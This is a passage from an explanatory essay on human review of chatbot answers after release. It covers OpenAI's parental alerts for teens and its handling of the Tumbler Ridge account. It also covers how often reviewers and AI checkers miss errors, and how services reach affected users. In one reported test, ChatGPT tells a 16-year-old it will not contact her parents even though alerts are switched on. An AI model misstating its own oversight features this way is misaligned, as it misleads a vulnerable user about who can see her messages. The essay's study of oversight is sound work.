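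OpenAI disputes the test. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and only afterwards added this to its help pages. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports the company's reply that most of the testing may have taken place before the controls were active. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but it does not give the numbers. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.

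The accounts linked for longer still count against OpenAI, but they may be few. If there were six, and alerts truly went out in 39% of such cases, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.39)^6 ≈ 0.05.

So the test could rule out a reliable system but not one that works a third of the time. The Institute's explanation is also uncertain. Its new accounts used the free version of ChatGPT, while the alerts it received came from paid accounts, so the history may not explain the difference. The objection about linking is hardly reassuring for parents, since someone who has just linked a teenager's account, perhaps out of worry, would expect alerts to work that evening.

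The two alerts that came within the hour suggest that OpenAI has become faster, but four alerts in several months of testing are far too few to show how often it meets its target. OpenAI should worry most about the comparison with AI mental health apps for teenagers, where the Institute found that similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI has a similar one-hour target for its Trusted Contact feature for adults. It gives the contact only the general reason for the message. The contact must have accepted the role beforehand, so at least one person knows that an alert may come. OpenAI has published no figures on how long these notifications take.

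### Tumbler Ridge: eight months between the flag and the attack

Canadian police said that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

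O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. Software had detected the account in June, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

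OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a company statement quoted on law firm Edelson's page *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The page, part of a campaign against OpenAI, summarises press reports that about a dozen employees had looked at the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that the company contacted the police only after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI found a second account that its systems for catching banned users had missed.

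Who made the decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. British Columbia has since sued the company in California over the failure to warn, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

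According to the company, its software detected the account and people read the conversations about eight months before the attack, so the review was not late. The remedy was inadequate, because closing an account does not stop a person from opening another or buying a weapon. It is impossible to say whether a referral to the police would have prevented the attack. They would have had to find enough evidence to act on, and keep acting on it for months.

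The word "imminent" was a large part of the problem. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so reviewers could apply the rule correctly and still fail to report a future killer. The rule didn't separate urgency from seriousness. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense before waking a police officer at 3 a.m., but a serious case that isn't urgent needs another route, such as a referral during working hours or a second review a month later. A ban makes the second review harder, because the user stops writing in the account reviewers know about.

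O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's referral criteria no longer require a user to name the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would now refer the June account. She added that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the detection software's thresholds. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026), the company still notifies the police only of an "imminent and credible" risk, though it applies the test more flexibly.

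O'Leary dated part of this change to several months before her letter, possibly before the attack. If so, OpenAI had a chance to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. She does not mention such a search in her letter. Whenever a service loosens its threshold after a mistake, it should recheck old cases against the new one, much as it would search old logs for everyone who received a faulty answer.

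OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The total works out to a little over two a day for a service with more than a billion weekly users. To judge whether the new threshold is right, people would also need OpenAI to publish how many cases its reviewers considered, how long each referral took and how often the police found a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

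### From an alert to a response

An alert has to go to someone who can help, and a parent often can. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders relies on the family, but that some parents make the problem worse. One of the Institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI's system allows a teenager only one linked parent, so the alert could go to the person endangering them. The adult version is better in this respect because the user chooses the contact. A service for teenagers could let them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

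OpenAI currently alerts nobody in the family if a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's. Golin says most parents don't use parental controls like these, partly because they are hard to find. If one family in five linked its accounts, even a perfect alert would reach the parents of only a fifth of the teenagers in danger.

The recipient also needs enough information to act. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that parents get a notice of the general concern and links to sources of help, but can't read the conversation. The alerts the Institute received said the child had "recently" written about the subject, but didn't give a time. A father who reads this at 7 a.m. doesn't know whether his daughter wrote it ten minutes ago or three days ago, and he should respond differently in each case. A time stamp would reveal almost nothing more about the conversation. OpenAI also didn't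 repeat either alert when the testers carried on with the same subjects, so a parent who handled the first one calmly would not learn that things had got worse.

The service also needs to know that someone has read the alert. Hospitals have tried to ensure this with a *hard stop*, which prevents a doctor from continuing until they deal with the warning. In a randomised trial by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), an almost unavoidable alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group. But four patients had to wait for treatment they needed, and the researchers ended the trial early. Because a hard stop is effective at changing what clinicians do, it can cause harm when the alert is wrong.

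Asking a parent to tap "I have seen this" does not carry that risk, and it lets the service distinguish alerts someone has read from those sitting in a spam folder. OpenAI's help page does not describe a confirmation step like this.

If nobody answers an alert, it should then go to someone else or through another channel. The strongest evidence for this comes from the trial of electronic triggers for delayed cancer diagnosis, where most of the follow-up happened only after a phone call. The delays in that trial lasted weeks, but a suicidal crisis would need a call within minutes. MindSite News reported at the launch that OpenAI might contact the police if it judged a child to be in danger and could not reach the parents. This is a sensible last step in a real emergency, but it could also send officers to a home where the parent was only asleep, so someone should try to phone the parent first.

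Night and weekend cover matters as much as any of this. If alerts arrive evenly through the day and reviewers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., two-thirds of the alerts arrive after hours and wait eight hours on average, even if reviewers clear the backlog instantly each morning. Over a weekend the wait is much longer. A global service also needs reviewers who understand how teenagers in different countries talk about distress, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget. Even a service with plenty of staff may have nobody on duty at 2 a.m. who reads Dutch.

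Finally, people need a way to contest a false alarm. In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity and removed the pictures from their accounts. Students could show that the alert was wrong only because they had kept copies, and the district later adjusted the software's settings. OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, and its alerts to parents include instructions for contacting the company. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that the company now also notifies parents when it bans a teenager over violence, so a mistaken ban can cause trouble at home before any appeal succeeds. If the company upholds an appeal, it should tell the parent too.

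### Is it right to read people's messages for this?

Many people tell a chatbot things because no one they know will find out. Canca, a researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News, doubts that any teenager would choose a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. If those teenagers move to a service without alerts, or stop mentioning suicide, the software will find fewer dangerous conversations and the teenagers may get less help than before. OpenAI raised a related concern in a statement quoted on Edelson's page, saying that too many police referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

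The reply is that some users in these conversations are talking about dying within the hour, and most people would want someone to step in if the user were their own child. A service can also limit the intrusion. OpenAI, for example, restricts what its reviewers can see, sends parents no transcripts, and notifies an adult's Trusted Contact only if the adult has opted in.

This reply is convincing for a real emergency, but most people whose messages reviewers read are not in one. In the example of 10,000 conversations, strangers read about 500 harmless private conversations a day at 95% specificity and about 50 at 99.5%. Better specificity therefore protects privacy as well as reviewers' time. A company that wants users to accept alerts should publish how many harmless conversations its staff read for each real danger they find.

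Nobody has measured how many teenagers stop confiding in a chatbot because of alerts, so the strength of that objection is unknown. Either way, a service shouldn't try to keep teenagers confiding by hiding the alerts from them. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, even though parental alerts were switched on for the account. A teenager who believes that and later learns that her mother got a text message will probably not confide in ChatGPT again, and may not trust the next service that offers help.

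## How much do reviewers notice when they do look?

A reviewer can read the right conversation in full and in good time and still miss the problem. In experiments where researchers knew which cases contained something to find, detection rates ranged from about 25% to more than 90%. Assuming a rate of 60% or 70% is convenient for arithmetic, but the rate in a real service could be much higher or lower.

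### Rare errors are easier to miss

In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the *low-prevalence effect*.

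Some harmful outputs are rarer still. If a chatbot gives 20 harmful answers in 10,000, the rate is 0.2%, and any one kind of error is rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

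Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these included, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

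These radiologists normally read mammograms in batches, hours or days after the scan, so their work is closer to late review than most laboratory tasks are. But in the second reading the radiologists also knew they were in a study, so the rate of cancer was not the only difference between the two readings.

When targets are rare, people might miss them because they become worse at distinguishing them from everything else, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people demanded, but no consistent change in how well they distinguished targets from everything else. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

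The mammography figures suggest that both things happened there. The usual measure of how well people tell targets apart is

d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. In the later sitting, the radiologists found 88% of cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases, so d′ was about 1.8. In the clinic they found 70% and wrongly flagged 20%, which gives about 1.4. If they had only become more cautious, and d′ had stayed at 1.8, the same fall in false alarms would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, well short of 30%. With only 50 cancers this is a rough estimate. It matters because a service can tell cautious reviewers to flag more, but that instruction won't help someone who has stopped reading carefully.

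The low-prevalence effect gives a service another reason to rank outputs by risk. In the example of 200 daily reviews, harmful answers make up 0.2% of a random sample and 6% of the top-ranked sample. Reviewers of the ranked sample see more harmful answers and will probably recognise a larger share of them. They are likely to overlook a larger share in the random sample, which the service needs to count the harmful answers that the ranking misses. An estimate of harm from the random sample will be too low unless the service corrects for the answers reviewers overlook.

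### Planted test cases

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the effect, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only successful one gave people short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

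Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, were more optimistic. They argued that people respond too hastily when targets are rare, and that misses fall sharply if people can correct a response. A late reviewer could easily have that option. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reported that being able to correct responses did not help in more difficult searches, and deciding whether medical advice is safe is surely difficult too.

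Airports already plant test cases by using software to add pictures of guns or bombs to some X-ray images of luggage, and many countries require this. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the results help identify screeners who miss too much, although some of the pictures look unrealistic.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 planted ones among 250 real trials and showed the students each planted target afterwards. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind.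 Planting only drug interactions may therefore not help a service's reviewers spot a missed suicide risk.

Feedback also has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned the result of every trial, probably because nearly every result confirmed that there was nothing to find. Planted errors have the opposite effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. People missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up 50% of the images that came with feedback than when they made up 20%.

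Planting enough cases to make errors seem common takes a lot of time. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which required about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. Volunteers found more targets than pairs of readers did under the Australian double-reading system, but they also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with a target from images without one.

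At that ratio, reviewers with time for 200 answers a day would spend 83 of their reviews on fakes and 117 on real answers. Suppose the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, as large a difference as Evans and colleagues found. If all 200 real answers were equally likely to be harmful, the share of harmful ones that reviewers found would fall from 70% to

0.88 × 117/200 ≈ 51%.

Planting a few answers a week takes much less effort, and it lets the service measure its own detection rate, which it can hardly do otherwise. If reviewers recognise 35 of 50 planted errors, the rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The only precaution needed is to make sure that staff don't try to phone the invented patients.

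### Answers that read well

Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so the misses weren't due to a single obscure mistake. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

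The rarity of errors probably explains little of this, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A more likely cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. But the physicians saw only AI drafts, and they might have missed the same errors in a colleague's replies. The experiment also tested approval before the replies were sent. A late reviewer reads the same kind of text but knows that somebody may already have relied on it.

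A detection rate of one-third would make late review much less effective. With 80% coverage and the 14-day harm from the earlier example, the share of people rescued would fall from about 36% to 20%. With 5% coverage, a recurring fault would reach an average of 60 people, instead of 33, by the time a reviewer first caught it.

Later work describes some shortcuts people take. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers about the AI agents that write code for them. Some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A clinician could make the same mistake if the record of a prescription renewal says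 the software found no drug interactions. Interviews can't show how often such shortcuts lead to missed errors, and most of these programmers worked for the same company as the researchers.

Omissions are especially hard to spot in fluent text. A lawyer can look up a citation to check whether it is false, but nothing in an AI-drafted document points to a precedent it should have mentioned. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, concludes that the only way to find such a gap is to redo the work. Likewise, an answer that gives the correct dose of ibuprofen but leaves out any question about blood thinners may contain no false sentences.

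Doctors, though, may find omissions no harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors.

### Knowing what happened next

Unlike someone who approves an answer before release, a late reviewer sometimes knows how it turned out, because the user has written again or gone to hospital. *Hindsight bias* then makes the result seem more predictable than it was, and *outcome bias* leads people to judge a decision by its result.

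Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anesthesiologists rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

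Radiologists have a similar problem when they look back at old mammograms for signs of a cancer found later. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers the first reader missed range from 10% to 35% and depend on whether the second reader knows about the cancer.

A bad outcome could make reviewers too harsh, but late reviewers may more often be too lenient, since most unsafe advice does no visible harm. Suppose the man on warfarin writes at 8 a.m. that his back feels much better. A reviewer who reads this an hour later may be inclined to let the chatbot's answer pass, and the next person on warfarin will then get it too. His good luck couldn't have influenced her if she had seen only the conversation up to that answer.

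A service can have the reviewer judge the answer before she sees what came afterwards, record her decision, and then read on. This takes little extra time in routine review. But after an alert about a possible overdose, she should read the latest message first, because helping the person matters more than measuring the error rate without bias.

Reviewers often disagree even when they have the same information, and a detection rate means little if they can't agree on what counts as a mistake. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, had physicians review the records of patients who had died in hospital. When one physician thought a death was probably or definitely preventable, a second physician was about as likely to call it definitely not preventable as to agree.

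Written standards can help graders agree on how serious an error is. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade how serious particular errors would be. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 without a written guide and 0.66 with one, though the models and some of the items also differed between the two tests. Two clinicians who applied the guide to separate samples matched the recorded grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

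### Eight tutors and a dull task

Reviewers also have to keep caring about the work. Faas and colleagues followed a group of tutors for three months, sitting in on twelve weekly meetings, holding two workshops and giving the tutors four questionnaires. Each tutor had to review at least five student conversations with an AI assistant a week, on top of teaching and marking. Their 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors skipped most of them.

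The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and called it "tedious" and "like a chore". Above all, they didn't know whether their comments did any good. For the first two months the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect what students saw. In the ninth week the researchers introduced a new interface and, for the first time, revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' comments.

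| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which conversations to review | Less boring, and more control |
| Sharing conversations with other tutors | A sense of community |
| Comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
| Sending messages to students | A more direct way to step in, but little sense of connection |
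| Saving conversations for later | Little used, though it helped one tutor get advice from colleagues |

In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors felt more competent after the changes, but seven felt either no closer or less close to other people through the task. The work was still repetitive, and they still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't remove that doubt if reviewers never see what their corrections lead to.

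Tutors who choose which conversations to review may pick the liveliest and pass over a dull one that contains a serious error. They wouldn't notice what they had missed, so a service should still assign some conversations at random.

The message feature may matter more to students than to tutors. Until the ninth week, a tutor who found a bad answer couldn't tell the student. After that, the tutor could send a note to the student's inbox without learning who the student was, though the student couldn't reply. A service can therefore keep its logs anonymous and still warn the person affected.

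The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One tutor saw a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in the next. They asked for a common standard, which someone in charge has to set before an interface can display it. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could make their judgement less independent of the system they were checking.

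The researchers did not measure how accurately the tutors reviewed, so the study does not show that bored tutors missed more errors. It was also small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. Still, someone who thinks her comments have no effect probably won't read the fortieth conversation as carefully as the first.

### How accurate are content moderators?

Content moderators do the same kind of task on a far larger scale. Zuckerberg (2018) wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. We can't work out their detection rate from that error rate. If 100 of 1,000 reported posts break the rules, a moderator who leaves every post up is wrong in only 10% of cases but detects none of the violations.

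Moderators may also change their standards without noticing. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which participants got no feedback and, as one category of item became rarer, began to put milder cases into it. A moderator might likewise remove an insult in a quiet week that she would have left up in a busy one. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, and feedback seems to affect which of the two occurs. In visual searches, though, withholding feedback has mostly weakened the low-prevalence effect rather than reversed it. A platform can check for drift in moderators' standards by giving them the same cases again months later.

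### Can a second reader or an AI checker help?

A second reader can find what the first overlooked, but the benefit depends on how the service combines their opinions. Suppose three physicians each recognise one harmful answer in three, as Biro's did, and make their mistakes independently. If the service acts only when at least two of them object, the chance of catching a harmful answer is

(1/3)³ + 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) ≈ 26%,

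which is worse than the 33% for one physician alone. If it acts when any of them objects, the chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But if each physician also wrongly objects to 5% of safe answers, the service will question 14% of them.

Epping and colleagues found that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when one cell in ten was cancerous. The majority opinion of seven students was wrong about them even more often, because voting helps only when each person is more likely than not to recognise the error.

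The example also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Chen and Howe cite Wolfe's finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too, and Becker and colleagues describe the overall evidence on double reading as mixed. In Utah, the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second couldn't catch anything the first overlooked.

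Having several people review the same output also leaves less time for outputs no one has read. Three physicians who each read a different harmful answer would catch one on average, while three who read the same answer would catch it 70% of the time. A service that reviews 5% of its outputs should therefore usually review more outputs before reviewing any twice. Second readings make more sense when people already review everything, or when a mistake could kill someone.

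AI checkers are worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and had language models compare the notes with the transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the checker gave the copy with the error a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having the models vote did not make them useful for finding omissions.

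The AI did better when it first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure found 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another found 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Even the first version missed more than six in ten of the incomplete notes, so a service shouldn't treat a pass from an AI checker as proof that nothing is missing.

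The same procedure might help a human reviewer of chatbot advice. She could list what the user said about medicines, illnesses and symptoms, then check whether the answer accounted for each item. If the man mentioned warfarin early in a long conversation, it would be on her list even if the chatbot's answer failed to account for it. None of these studies tested whether clinicians who review chats detect more problems this way.

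### What a late reviewer has in her favor

A late reviewer can take her time because the user already has an answer. She can look up a drug interaction or ask a pharmacist. But the extra time helps only if the service allows it and she uses it to check something. In experiments, simply making people wait before responding did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and moderators with less than a minute per report have little time to look anything up.

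She also has the whole transcript. A user may mention the decisive fact only after the chatbot has answered, perhaps by thanking it for the advice and adding that they had a blood clot last year. Someone who approved the answer before release would not have seen that message.

Sometimes the reviewer also knows the outcome, which biases her judgement of the answer but can greatly help her rescue the patient. If the man writes again at 7 a.m. to ask why his stools have turned black, a clinician will recognise a possible sign of stomach bleeding. His message makes the error much harder to overlook, but if she reads it at 9 a.m., he may already have been bleeding for hours.

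## What can be done once an error is found?

After a reviewer recognises a harmful answer, someone still has to help the people it affected and fix the system that produced it. These are usually different people's jobs, so a company can do one well and neglect the other.

### Reaching the person

The clinician who reads the 11 p.m. answer about ibuprofen needs to know who asked the question and how to contact him. The user must also have agreed that a stranger may read his messages and phone him about his health. The service should ask for this consent when he signs up, because it can't ask later if it has no way to reach him.

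Hospitals lose contact with many patients once they leave. *Real-world Use of Molecular Point-of-care Testing for Sexually Transmitted Infections* compares two ways of testing emergency patients. When the department ran the test on the spot, 42 of 44 patients who tested positive learned their result. When a central laboratory ran it, most results came after the patient had gone home, and only 21 of 34 who tested positive learned theirs.

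Some patients leave no phone number, and some numbers no longer work. *Association of a Callback Program With Emergency Department Revisit Rates* reports that 2,838 of 10,948 emergency patients (26%) had no number or didn't give one. In *ReLink strategy in diagnosed-but-untreated hepatitis C-positive patients in Germany*, staff phoned 100 people who had never been treated for hepatitis C. Twenty-three answered and made an appointment, 40 didn't answer, and 29 had apparently invalid numbers. A second round of calls, emails and letters to 69 people produced only two more appointments. A service that calls the next morning should do better, because fewer people will have changed their number.

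*Pharmacist-Driven Culture and Sexually Transmitted Infection Testing Follow-Up Program* (Shealy, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which hospitals failed to reach between 7% and 57% of patients by phone. If a quarter of users have no number on record and calls to the rest fail at those rates, a service will reach between 32% and 69% of the people it needs to warn. This range is rough because the failure rates come from different hospitals. The earlier calculation, in which reviewers rescued 2.2% of people facing a 14-day harm, assumed that every call succeeded. With these contact rates, the share falls to between 0.7% and 1.5%.

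Faster review doesn't ensure that staff can reach the people affected. At the hospital Shealy and colleagues studied, a trainee pharmacist took over checking test results that arrived after emergency patients had left. The average time from discharge to review fell from 75 hours to 48, and the time to the first attempt at contact fell from 80 hours to 62. But the share of patients staff could contact only by letter rose from 5% to 19%. The trainee had no fixed workspace or designated phone, which Shealy and colleagues think may have made patients harder to reach.

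Someone must also be responsible for following up. *BundlED Up*, a review of efforts to improve antibiotic use in emergency departments, describes a comparison between pharmacists and charge nurses who checked late test results. The pharmacists left 4% of the necessary follow-up undone, and the nurses left 47%. Both groups first looked at the results about equally early, within a few hours, so the gap must have arisen mostly afterward.

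Many services have never decided who should do this work. In *Recontact in clinical practice*, 19 of 20 British genetics services said they had recontacted former patients with important new information, but only three did so routinely and seven had a procedure for it.

When one fault affects thousands of people, managers may delay the warning. Maguire, Bokhour and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events*, interviewed 97 people about nine incidents in the US veterans' health system, such as improper cleaning of endoscopes. Each incident may have affected between 168 and 6,805 patients. One hospital director waited weeks for approval of the letters and felt the delay made the hospital seem to be hiding something. Most of the patients interviewed would have preferred a phone call to the certified letter they got. An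 AI company could avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance who approves a warning and roughly how to word it.

### Getting the person to act

Patients don't always do as asked when a hospital phones them about an error. The hospital in Seoul that re-reads emergency scans has an unusually careful system. For a serious discrepancy, the senior radiologist phones a liaison doctor on a dedicated line, software texts the doctors on call, and the hospital then phones the patient. Even so, Son and colleagues found that only about 60–80% of recalled patients returned to the emergency department, depending on their illness. Some of the others needed only an outpatient appointment and some chose a clinic instead, so not everyone who stayed away ignored the warning.

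A letter saying that a result has changed can make very little impression. For *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing*, Halverson, Connors and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people whose genetic test results a laboratory had reinterpreted. The clinic had notified all 20, but three denied that their result had changed, and all three had been notified by letter. The interviews took place two to six years after the notices, so some people would naturally have forgotten. But six people whose new result could have affected their care also showed little interest in it or understanding of it. One woman described her updated report as "gobbledygook".

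A correction from a chatbot service should start by telling the user what to do. "Don't take any more ibuprofen, and call us if you notice bleeding" is much more useful than "Our earlier answer contained an inaccuracy".

### When nobody knows who the user is

Someone who uses a chatbot without an account may be impossible to identify. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) faced a similar problem when American patients caught a highly drug-resistant infection at a surgical facility in Mexico. According to *Extensively Drug-Resistant Carbapenemase-Producing Pseudomonas aeruginosa and Medical Tourism*, the CDC didn't initially have the patients' names, so in January 2019 it posted public warnings, which major news outlets covered. In March, a travel agency supplied contact details. Health officials could then phone the people who were at higher risk because their surgery was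 the most recent.

A chatbot company might have no such agency to ask. Public warnings also depend on people recognising that the warning applies to them and coming forward. *Risk of HIV transmission by healthcare workers* describes an investigation of a dental practice where patients had to seek testing themselves, and only a minority of those potentially exposed did.

The service can at least put a correction in the original conversation, where an anonymous user will see it if they come back. The tutors in an earlier section could similarly warn students through an inbox. But people don't always return, even for information they asked for. *Who fails to return within 30 days after being tested positive* cites studies in which 3–30% of people never came back for their results from tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. A man who thinks the chatbot has already answered his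 question has even less reason to return.

One compromise is to let people chat anonymously but offer to take a phone number when they ask about medicines or symptoms. The chatbot could explain that a clinician will check the answer later and may need to correct it. Some users would decline, but they would know that nobody could warn them if the answer was wrong.

### Correcting a belief

A late correction can work well on beliefs. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

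Tags shown after a headline reduced misclassification by 25.3% compared with the control group, while tags shown alongside it reduced misclassification by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased misclassification by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think that readers who had already judged the headline treated the tag as feedback, which made it easier to remember. Readers who saw "false" first may have paid little attention to the headline.

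This is encouraging for late review, but the advantage of showing tags afterwards may not apply to a chatbot's mistakes. For false headlines alone, the difference between showing tags afterwards and showing them alongside could have been due to chance. The advantage was clearer for true headlines, but a service that corrects an error is dealing with a false statement. So the experiments give good reason to think a correction still works after someone has read the falsehood, but little reason to prefer it to a warning shown with the answer.

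The "late" tags came immediately after each headline. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might help more, because delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but they didn't test one. Everyone in the experiments saw the tags, whereas many chatbot users may never open a correction.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and that they work best when they give a detailed reason. It cites evidence that corrections were equally effective whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or from another user. A chatbot may therefore be able to deliver a correction itself. But a user it has just misled might reasonably trust the second answer no more than the first, so including a clinician's name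 could still help.

### When the person has already acted

The man with the bad back may fully believe the correction, but he has already taken two tablets. He also needs to know what signs of bleeding to look for, and a correction that only fixes the facts wouldn't include them.

Genetic testing provides a much more serious example. One woman whom Halverson and colleagues interviewed had breast cancer and a variant that the laboratory considered likely to be harmful. Her surgeons recommended removing both breasts, and she agreed. The next year, the clinic told her that the laboratory now considered the variant's significance uncertain and that doctors no longer recommended preventive surgery. She understood the correction, but it came too late to affect her decision.

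Another woman in the study learned of a similar change shortly before her operation, and only because her niece, who had the same variant, used a different laboratory. The woman's own laboratory had changed its interpretation without telling the clinic, so the correction had not reached her.

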